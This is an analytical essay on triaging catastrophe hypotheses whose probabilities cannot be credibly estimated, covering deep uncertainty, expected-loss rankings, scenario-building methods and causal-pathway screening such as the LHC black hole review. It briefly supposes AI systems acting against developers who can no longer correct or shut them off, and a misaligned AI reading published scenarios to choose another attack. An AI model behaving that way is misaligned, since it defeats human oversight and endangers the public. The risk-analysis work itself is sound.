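# Methods for triaging catastrophe hypotheses whose probabilities cannot be estimated

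## Why some catastrophes have no credible probability

Triage of catastrophe hypotheses means sorting possible disasters when there is not enough money, time or attention to deal with them all. A catastrophe hypothesis is a claim that a specified chain of events could cause harm on a very large scale. Governments do this sorting when they draw up national risk registers, climate scientists when they decide which extreme outcomes to study, and AI developers when they choose which dangerous behaviours to test for. The usual method, which comes from insurance and engineering, is to multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do and start with the largest product. This works for car accidents, which leave plenty of records, and even for asteroid strikes, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones.

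For many of the gravest hypotheses, the probability in that multiplication is in doubt. Estimates exist, often several for the same hypothesis, but none is credible. A credible probability rests on frequencies, a tested model or forecasters with a measured record, so that informed people would accept it within a useful range.

Some virologists alter influenza viruses to learn what would make them more dangerous, and critics fear that one could escape from a laboratory and cause a pandemic. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares two published estimates of the chance that such work causes a pandemic. Both estimates use the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and biosecurity then fails, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

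The probability of an ice sheet collapse is hard to estimate because the physics is poorly understood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, applies the label "deep uncertainty" to a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet at more than 3°C of warming, as Farber (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*. A surprise attack is hard to forecast because its planners hide their preparations and can change their minds. The forecast can also affect whether the attack happens, because if a government believes the warning and mobilises, it may deter the attack. Superforecasters, volunteers with outstanding records of predicting world events, lose much of their accuracy on questions that look more than 12 months ahead.

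The fourth case is loss of control of an AI system, in which the system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent several months estimating the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the experts' 75th percentile (12%) with the superforecasters' 25th percentile (close to zero) and finds a gap of at least a hundredfold. AI has changed a great deal since then and the forecasts have presumably moved too, but the tournament is still good evidence of how far apart informed people can stay after months of argument.

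### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

The standard terms for these kinds of ignorance go back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. The only unknown is how a particular case will turn out, and pooling many cases, as an insurer does, largely removes that problem. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which the distribution is also unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. The West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, can't be pooled with many others like it.

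In most textbook treatments of Knightian uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes and knows which are worse. Under deep uncertainty, the decision-maker may lack even that knowledge. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model that connects the main driving forces, the probability distributions for its key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. A government is therefore deeply uncertain if the scientists advising it each have a firm view of how an ice sheet breaks up but their views conflict, or if its ministers cannot agree how much a flood in the year 2300 should matter today.

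Technologies that do not exist yet add further gaps. When the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wrote about the fears surrounding nanotechnology, such as self-replicating machines, nobody knew whether the machines were feasible or what they would look like. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he used the term "great uncertainty" for cases in which people may also lack a list of their options, a list of the consequences, or a way to tell which experts to rely on. Hansson thought risk analysis, which was developed for well-defined dangers from well-known technologies, had little to contribute to such cases.

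Unawareness is a further case, in which nobody has thought of the possibility at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An unaware person cannot give the event even a very wide range of probabilities, because they have not conceived of it. Schipper reproduces a short proof by Dekel and colleagues that unawareness fits badly with ordinary decision theory. Suppose a model lists every possible state of the world, and the agent always knows that some state on the list holds. Suppose also that an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that they do not know it, never knows that they are unaware of it, and is unaware of being unaware of it. Then the agent cannot be unaware of anything. The usual framework of states and probabilities therefore cannot represent a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

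An unknown pathogen is only partly foreseen. Health agencies anticipate the category and can stockpile protective equipment against it, but they have no conception of the particular organism. *Beyond Uncertainty*, a short book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, is motivated by the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, although they cannot say what the surprise will be.

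### Why expected loss fails to rank

Expected loss is probability times harm. Suppose the catastrophe in hypothesis A would kill 10 million people, and estimates of its probability range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The catastrophe in hypothesis B would kill 100,000 people, with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

| Hypothesis | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths |
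| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |

A's range of expected deaths extends past B's at both ends. A would kill a hundred times as many people as B, so it ranks first whenever its probability is more than a hundredth of B's. That threshold is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on B's probability, and is well inside A's range. B is therefore worse if A's probability is below 1 in 100,000, and A is worse if it is above 1 in 10,000, wherever B falls in its own range.

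If each range is replaced with a middle value, the result depends on which mean is used. The arithmetic mean of A's limits is about 0.5%, which gives 50,000 expected deaths against 550 for B. The geometric mean, a more natural choice for a range that spans several powers of ten, is 1 in 10,000, which gives 1,000 expected deaths against 316. A comes first both times, but a ministry that divided its budget in proportion to expected loss would give B about 1% of the money using arithmetic means and about 24% using geometric means. That difference would come from the choice of mean, not from evidence about either catastrophe.

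To settle the order in the example, it is often enough to know whether A's probability is above or below the tipping point, without estimating it precisely. Evidence about how the harm would come about can sometimes show this.

### Where the published numbers come from

The published record suggests that a range as wide as A's is realistic. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, a term they used broadly for human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes commonly associated with either. Of the 66 sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least in part on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

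Researchers who have a historical record usually extrapolate from it. Some assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a curve on which events become rarer in a regular way as they get larger, and use the curve to estimate how often attacks far larger than any on record would occur. Researchers without a precedent break the event into a chain of steps and multiply the conditional probabilities, as in the influenza estimates. One estimate for nuclear war multiplies four such probabilities, and its author says he chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

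Both approaches rely on an incomplete historical record. An event with a true probability of 0.4% a year has about a 67% chance of never occurring in a given century, and an analyst with only that century's data could easily conclude that it never happens. Recorded near misses help to correct this. The record also cannot include a catastrophe that would have left no one alive to keep it. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for this gap when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but most estimates ignore it.

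Beard and colleagues rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy. Each did poorly on at least one count. The best overall were Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked events with conditional probabilities attached), adaptations of large scientific models, and structured ways of drawing out expert judgement. All of these are hard for a small group to use. As of 2020 nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk. The ratings are informal, and another team might well rate some methods differently. Beard and colleagues also complain that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when sounder ones exist, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. For example, a much-cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic.

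Seth Baum replied in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank). The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply a frequency for them. Baum split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂, with P₂ = P(S ≥ S_T)

P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that its severity, S, reaches the threshold S_T at which civilisation collapses. Analysts can often tackle P₁ with standard methods. P₂ depends on how well the survivors would cope, for which there is almost no data, and on where the threshold lies, which analysts can only guess. An error in either factor carries over to their product.

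Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, and argued that decisions only sometimes need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought the field could readily improve on both. They also stressed that the appropriateness of a probability claim depends on the context. A rough figure may be good enough to start a research project but far too weak to justify a ban.

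### Stating a credence anyway

A Bayesian will object that this standard is too strict, because a probability is a degree of belief, or credence, and doesn't require a long run of similar cases. Anyone can state a credence for anything, give reasons for it, and revise it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. A decision-maker also can't avoid acting on some credence. If the two problems are equally tractable, an agency that funds work on B ahead of A behaves as though A's probability were less than a hundredth of B's. It might as well write the number down so that others can challenge it.

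Knight conceded that in a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into odds and treat those odds like any others. He thought truly isolated cases were rare, except for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life, and catastrophes look much like that exception.

But a credence can be an honest report of what someone believes and still be useless for ranking. People who start with different estimates normally converge as they see more evidence. Where evidence is sparse, their estimates depend mostly on where they started, and few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. If one informed adviser puts A at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, the ranking depends mostly on which of them the minister asked.

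Track records do not settle which forecaster to believe about rare dangers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates rare dangers, sometimes by orders of magnitude. A judge would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which averages squared errors. The paper also argues that AI forecasts probably err on the high side, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. This argument is less convincing, because nobody can measure the bias of forecasts whose accuracy can't be measured.

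An analyst who cannot justify a single probability can still give a range. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability, and it represents a person's belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The lowest and highest of their probabilities are the limits of the belief, which for hypothesis A are 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that refusing to narrow such a range may be "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant a number.

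Adam Elga raised a well-known objection to using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same event in quick succession. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, and the second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, yet a person with a wide enough range of probabilities may find it permissible to refuse both. Defenders of imprecise probabilities have proposed repairs, and the dispute continues.

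The more pressing difficulty for triage is that some members of the committee put A first and others B, so someone has to supply a further rule. Farber sees several attractions in the α-maxmin rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with the weight α on the worst case expressing pessimism. Applied to expected deaths, it scores A at 100,000α + 10(1 − α) and B at 1,000α + 100(1 − α). A comes first for every α above about 0.001, so even a near-total optimist would start with A. But this result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 100 at the top of A's probability range. If that limit were 1 in 20,000, B would come first at every α. The rule therefore moves the argument to which extremes are plausible enough to consider, and Farber counts it as a merit that politicians and the public can follow such an argument.

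### Four outcomes and two errors

Triage requires a decision about each hypothesis, not a complete ranking, and there are four options. Acting means spending now to make the catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Investigating means paying for research that could change the decision. Monitoring means only watching for particular signs that would reopen the case. Setting a hypothesis aside means spending nothing on it, and preferably recording the reasons.

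Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, told US agencies that could not estimate likelihoods to present a range of plausible scenarios. It also told them to consider more research before making a rule if the uncertainty significantly affected their conclusion about net benefits. Farber objected in 2022 that the circular gave no help with building the scenarios or using them afterwards. The advice to consider more research was reasonable, since early information can be very valuable. Farber cites an estimate that such information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product.

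An agency can go wrong by neglecting a real threat or by spending on an empty one, and a simple inequality connects the two errors. Let L be the deaths a catastrophe would cause, r the fraction of them that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure, counted as the deaths the same money could prevent elsewhere. The measure is worth its cost when

p > C / (rL)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. For hypothesis A, a measure that would halve the deaths and costs the equivalent of 500 lives pays off only if p exceeds 1 in 10,000, which is exactly what the advisers dispute. A measure with the same effect that costs four lives pays off anywhere in A's range, and the dispute about p stops mattering. Robust decision-making, which looks for measures that perform acceptably across many scenarios, exploits openings of this sort.

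The inequality gives equal weight to a life lost to either error, but the errors differ in other ways. Neglecting a real threat may be irreversible, and those who made the mistake may have no chance to learn from it. Spending on an empty threat at most wastes the budget and loses whatever benefits the precaution blocks, and an agency can stop. But the agency may not notice that it should, since a threat that never existed looks much like one that the programme averted. The waste also recurs with every new hypothesis, and people can invent hypotheses faster than anyone can fund responses to them. Farber considers it dangerous to treat catastrophes as marginal in an analysis, yet he also calls planning purely for the worst case a blunt tool when precaution is expensive. On that reasoning, a ban on a valuable technology should require much more evidence than monitoring, which should require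 very little.

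## Building the list of scenarios

An agency cannot act on, investigate or monitor a hypothesis that is missing from its list. Omitting a hypothesis has the same effect as deciding to set it aside, but without anyone making that decision or recording reasons that can be checked later. Without a structured method, people tend to list the last disaster and a few that resemble it. Four techniques extend the list by drawing entries from experts in many fields, the parts of a physical site, combinations of a few chosen dimensions, and the characteristics of a technology.

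### Horizon scans

Horizon scanning collects early signs of change from many people and narrows them down by repeated voting. In a typical scan of bioengineering, each participant asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few short descriptions of emerging issues. The organisers merge duplicates, remove the submitters' names and send everyone the long list. Participants score each issue privately, discuss the higher-scoring ones at a workshop, and then score privately again. The organisers publish the top of the final list.

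*A Transatlantic Perspective on 20 Emerging Issues in Biological Engineering* (Wintle et al., 2017) narrowed 70 issues to 20 in this way. One of the 20 was the use of engineered organisms to make illegal drugs. *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020* (Kemp et al., 2020) repeated the exercise with a larger and more international group of 38, whose final list included malicious uses of neurochemicals.

The first round widens the list and later rounds narrow it, which can remove catastrophe scenarios that should have been kept. The 2017 group wanted issues that could have a global impact and were little known outside the field, so a familiar danger could score badly however serious it was. Averaging also works against an idea that only one participant understands. Suppose 19 people give an issue 20 points out of 100 and the one specialist gives it 100. Its average is 24, so it ranks below an issue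 that everybody rates at 30. An agency that uses a scan for triage should keep the long list and re-examine the issues whose scores differed most.

### Catalogues for nuclear waste

Engineers who assess underground stores for nuclear waste have to consider what could happen to a site over 10,000 years or more. They start from a catalogue of features, events and processes. A feature is a lasting property of the site, such as a fracture in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as the corrosion of the containers, continues for a long time. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, maintains an international catalogue, and a national team can check its own list against it for gaps.

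The team then goes through the entries one at a time and records a reason for each one it leaves out. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico for waste from the US nuclear weapons programme, three reasons are acceptable: the regulations exclude the entry, it is too improbable, or it would not significantly affect the repository's performance. An entry is too improbable if its probability is below 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year.

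Next, the team combines the remaining entries into scenarios. In New Mexico the main worry is that someone looking for oil or gas will someday drill into the waste without knowing it is there. One borehole might pass through the waste into a pocket of pressurised brine below it. Another might reach only the waste. If both exist, brine can rise through the first, flow through the waste and leave by the second. An analyst who considered boreholes one at a time would miss that route.

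Other fields could easily copy the practice of writing down why each entry was excluded, which lets a later team reopen an entry when the reason no longer holds. The probability limit is much harder to copy. Geologists can sometimes defend a figure near 1 in 100 million a year for a volcano at a particular site, but nobody can defend a figure for the loss of control of an AI system, so applying the limit to that hypothesis would mean relying on a guess. Screening entries one at a time can also discard two that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

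### Grids

To build a grid of scenarios, the analyst picks a few dimensions, gives each at least two values, and writes a scenario for every combination. Three yes-or-no dimensions give 2³ = 8 scenarios. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this approach in the 1940s and called it morphological analysis.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study of government planning, use a grid of this size for each of four kinds of AI threat. For biological threats they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether the actor has the authority to use the capability in this way, and whether the capability is concentrated or widespread. Applied to engineered microbes in general, the same questions might produce these scenarios:

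| Intended? | Authorised? | Widespread? | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | A government with an advanced laboratory uses a biological weapon |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dozens of governments acquire cheap biological weapons and use them in a regional war |
| Yes | No | No | A scientist steals a dangerous strain from a leading laboratory and releases it |
| Yes | No | Yes | A terrorist group makes a virus with mail-order equipment |
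| No | Yes | No | A virus escapes from a licensed high-security laboratory |
| No | Yes | Yes | Thousands of farms use approved soil microbes, which exchange genes and ruin a staple crop |
| No | No | No | A researcher at a leading laboratory runs a forbidden experiment and becomes infected |
| No | No | Yes | An amateur ignores the safety rules and releases a virus by accident |

A brainstorming group will probably think of the terrorists, the government weapon and the laboratory leak. It is much less likely to think of the farms, where everybody has permission, nobody means any harm and no single farm does anything dangerous. Antibiotic resistance has grown largely out of the lawful use of antibiotics by millions of doctors, patients and farmers, which suggests that this cell deserves an entry.

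Grids grow quickly as dimensions are added. Ten yes-or-no dimensions give 1,024 cells, too many to write up with care. Analysts can shrink the grid by looking for pairs of values that contradict each other. Ten dimensions have only 180 pairs to check, and each contradiction rules out 256 cells.

The dimensions of a grid also limit which scenarios an analyst can find. The table above has no dimension for speed, so a slow disaster and a fast one share a cell, and the analyst may write down only the fast one. Mengesha and colleagues pick the most severe scenario when several fit a cell, and they accept that another team would draw a different grid. They argue that bias is probably unavoidable and that it is better to make it visible. This seems right, because a critic can spot a missing dimension far more easily than a scenario that a brainstorming group failed to think of.

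### Indexing by system characteristics

In the nuclear industry, probabilistic risk assessment breaks a plant into components, estimates how often each one fails, and works out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. A general-purpose AI system can't be divided into components this way, and it can fail in ways its designers never listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore indexes hazards by the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as sending email or running code), and the parts of society it could affect.

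*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises how assessors use the index. They consider how characteristics might interact and whether each could be a bottleneck, the one thing whose absence currently prevents some harm. They also consider what could go wrong if the system is good at something or bad at it. For example, a system that knows pharmacology well might help a poisoner, while one that knows it poorly might tell a nurse the wrong dose. Assessors trace each hazard forward to its effects on society. They also work backwards from an area such as the electricity supply to the characteristics that would make harm there possible, which may reveal hazards that the forward pass missed.

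Wisakanto and colleagues then ask for likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The bands avoid false precision, but hypothesis A from the previous section would span several of them, since its probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The index is useful for building a list even if nobody can fill in the bands. It is probably weakest on harms that arise between systems, which Wisakanto and colleagues note are hard to predict by studying each system in isolation.

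### Skew

In the mid-2000s the US government adopted 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide its preparations for emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that twelve of them concerned terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. An exploding chlorine tank and contaminated food appeared as attacks, although either can happen by accident. A grid that classified scenarios by intent (deliberate or not) and cause (natural or technological) would have shown that technological accidents were missing.

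Officials used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, so the skew carried over into the capability list. If planners score a measure by counting the scenarios it helps with, one that works only against terrorists scores 12 out of 15, while one that works only against natural disasters scores at most 3. The scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

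### Coverage

You can see skew within a single list, but to find gaps in its coverage you usually have to compare it with others. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. They collected published classifications, extracted every entry, and sorted the entries into seven domains and their subdomains. They have updated the collection several times since.

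| Version | Documents | Extracted risks | Subdomains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The extra subdomain covers risks from several AI systems interacting, such as collusion and cascading failures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's overview page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still listed 24 subdomains in June 2026. So the project added one subdomain over 948 further entries, and none over the last 113.

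The evidence that this list is nearly complete at the level of broad categories is weaker than it seems. Many of the 1,725 entries overlap. When an entry fits no existing category, Slattery and colleagues may widen an old category instead of creating a new one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) adds a taxonomy of risks from robots and another on AI systems that do scientific research, and the existing subdomains absorbed both. In the journal version, *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) expect new categories to emerge where the present domains meet, giving the combination of language models with robots as an example. They could place only 87% of the entries. The rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk, and a really new idea might first appear in a vague entry.

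Each document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them. Only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. If each document independently had a 3% chance of mentioning a topic, all 74 would miss it about 10% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would all miss it nearly half the time. The documents draw on one another, so the true chance of a shared gap is probably higher. A count that has stopped rising is therefore decent evidence that the collection includes what AI researchers commonly discuss, but it is weak evidence about dangers that hardly anyone has raised.

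### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a standing process for adding scenarios to a list and quantifying them. It divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. In each round, a team tries to move an event from the third group to the second by writing a detailed scenario. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost, and also updates its figures for events that really happen. The organisers combine the estimates, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

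One model for building the list comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, including property damage, the cost of interrupted business and claims from injured workers. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east.

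To add up losses over time, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the losses are independent draws from one distribution with mean ξ. The expected loss per year is then λξ. If a catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year.

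An analyst who uses only history estimates λ by dividing the number of recorded catastrophes by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the recorded losses. For a radioactive car bomb in an American city, the result is zero. Carpenter and colleagues allow for such an analyst picking up some of the imagined risks anyway, through casual speculation, and write π for the fraction picked up. The analyst's estimate then falls short of the underwriters' by

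(1 − π₁)λ₁ξ₁ + (1 − π₂)λ₂ξ₂ + …

with one term for each imagined risk, and with the underwriters' own estimates for λ and ξ. If the underwriters put one risk at $200 million a year and the analyst picks up a tenth of it, the shortfall is $180 million.

The formula measures the distance between two estimates, neither of which need be close to the truth. If the underwriters exaggerate a risk tenfold, the shortfall grows tenfold and the process appears ten times as valuable. Suppose that the true expected loss is $200 million a year, the underwriters say $500 million, and the analyst says zero. The underwriters are wrong by $300 million and the analyst by only $200 million. In general, when the analyst's estimate is zero, the underwriters come closer only if their figure is less than twice the true one. That condition is hard to meet for hazards on which informed estimates differ a hundredfold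 or more. (Measuring errors as ratios favors the underwriters, because zero is infinitely far from any positive number.) Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation improves risk evaluation if it produces new scenarios. It plausibly improves the list of scenarios, but it does not necessarily improve the loss estimate.

When they add errors in the underwriters' loss estimates to the model, they assume the errors average out to zero. They also assume catastrophes arrive independently, although they acknowledge that a newly discovered weakness could set off a run of attacks, and that one failure can cause others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, because an attacker or a misaligned AI system might read the published ones and choose something else.

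Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a scenario from being judged likely because it is frightening. Underwriters who had no part in writing a scenario are freer to call it very unlikely. If they are as frightened as the writers, however, a single scenario can push the estimated loss past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. The Atlanta exercise does not test how well underwriters would resist this fear, because its insurers estimate what the bomb would cost, not how often such bombs will go off. Engineers can model the spread of caesium and insurers know what they have insured downtown, but this helps little in estimating the frequency of a kind of attack that has never happened.

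### Splitting and merging entries

The Atlanta scenario also raises the problem of how broad an entry should be. The chance of that exact bomb going off on that corner at that minute was practically zero. Estimating the scenario's frequency makes sense only if it stands for a class of events, and somebody has to decide whether that class is car bombs in Atlanta, radioactive bombs in American cities, or terrorist attacks in general.

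Splitting one scenario into several can change a ranking without any change in the evidence. Suppose an agency expects 900 deaths a year from engineered pandemics and 500 from nuclear war, and can fund work only on the top entry. Pandemics come first. If the agency splits them into laboratory accidents, state attacks and terrorist attacks, with 300 expected deaths each, nuclear war comes first. A related problem is that entries can overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who rated the 24 AI risk subdomains placed both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" among the five most severe, although an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could belong to either.

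Dividing a budget in proportion to expected loss avoids the first problem, because the three parts of the pandemic entry still add up to 900, but not the second, because the same deaths are counted twice when entries overlap. This approach also needs probabilities, which are often missing. Without them, planners tend to count entries or votes, and splitting then has the opposite effect, because an entry that appears in three versions gets three times the weight. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, the make-up of the scenario list acts as a hidden set of weights.

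A sensible rule is to split an entry when its parts need different measures and to merge entries when one measure would address them all. Laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks need separate entries when an agency is choosing how to prevent a pandemic, because better laboratory safety does little to stop a terrorist. They can share an entry when the agency is deciding how many masks to stockpile.

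## Screening scenarios by causal mechanism

Without credible probabilities, the most useful evidence for shortening a list of scenarios is the causal pathway, the ordered steps by which a starting condition would produce the harm. The analyst writes out the pathway for each scenario and labels every step. A step is demonstrated if somebody has observed it under similar conditions, supported by theory if a well-tested model predicts it, and an assumption if the scenario requires it but there are no better grounds for it. The analyst then looks for a block, which is a step that cannot happen or that something reliably prevents, and ranks the scenarios by what remains unblocked.

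A strong reason to think a hypothesis's causal mechanism cannot work can settle its ranking even when estimates of its probability vary widely. For example, hypothesis A might rank above or below hypothesis B, depending on which adviser is right about A's probability. If A turns out to need a machine that would break the laws of thermodynamics, it goes to the bottom of the list without anyone having to agree on a number.

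The kind of block also helps an agency choose among its four options. A block that rests on physics or long observation is a reason to set the scenario aside. A block that rests on what people cannot yet do is a reason to monitor the scenario, since they may learn. If nothing blocks the scenario but several steps are assumptions, research on those steps is usually the best use of the money. If nothing blocks the scenario and most steps are demonstrated, the agency should probably act. Severity still matters, because a minor accident with an open pathway should not outrank a pandemic with a partly open one.

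European AI policy already uses a form of this test. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers should specify the pathways through which a serious risk might arise. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model containing knowledge that could help with weapons, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the knowledge a hazard because it can also serve medical research and may never lead to harm.

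Chin also separates linear pathways from non-linear ones, in which feedback loops or small interacting failures add up to a disaster even though each part works as intended. A chain of steps describes such disasters poorly, so an analyst who searches it for one blocked step may be too reassured.

### A black hole in a collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, asked a group of physicists to examine this and other disaster scenarios. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis and colleagues, 2008) drew on calculations by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. The pathway from a collision to the Earth's destruction has four steps.

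| Step | Mark | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A collision makes a black hole | Assumed | Possible only in speculative theories with extra dimensions |
| The black hole survives | Assumed | Contradicts the prediction that small black holes evaporate |
| The Earth's gravity traps it | Supported by theory | Head-on collisions can leave their products moving slowly |
| It grows fast enough to matter | Blocked | Old, dense stars still exist |

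According to the standard theory of gravity, the collider would need about a million billion times more energy to make a black hole. Theories with extra dimensions of space lower that requirement, and physicists couldn't rule all of them out. Even if a black hole did form, Stephen Hawking's calculation from the 1970s implies that one so small would give off radiation and evaporate almost at once. Most physicists accept the calculation, but nobody has observed a black hole evaporating, so a cautious reviewer would not rely on it alone.

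The simplest argument for the collider's safety, that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the collider produces, is incomplete. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so the products move very fast, and a neutral black hole would fly straight through the planet. A head-on collision between two beams could produce one slow enough for the Earth to capture.

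Giddings and Mangano therefore asked how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. In some versions of the theory, it would need billions of years to do any damage. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Observation therefore rules out the last step even if Hawking's calculation is wrong, and the scenario can be set aside.

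### Flaws in the blocking argument

A block is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning can change. In the collider case, an earlier CERN safety study, from 2003, relied on black holes evaporating. Its conclusion was probably right, but the block was weaker than readers may have thought.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider as their test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that a safety argument gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that the argument is sound. It might be unsound because the underlying theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out, or because somebody made a mistake in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

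P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument. Refining the argument until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

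An error of this kind occurred at the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. The designers' arithmetic may have been perfect, but they assumed that one of the bomb's ingredients would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the yield was about two and a half times the prediction.

Adding a second argument helps far more than refining the first. Suppose the second also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that either argument, if sound, is enough to keep the risk at one in a billion. If their flaws are independent, both fail one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But arguments from the same discipline tend to share assumptions. If one flaw in ten would ruin both, the total risk is about one in ten million, which is better than with a single argument but much worse than the independent calculation suggests. The white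 dwarf argument is therefore valuable because it does not depend on Hawking radiation.

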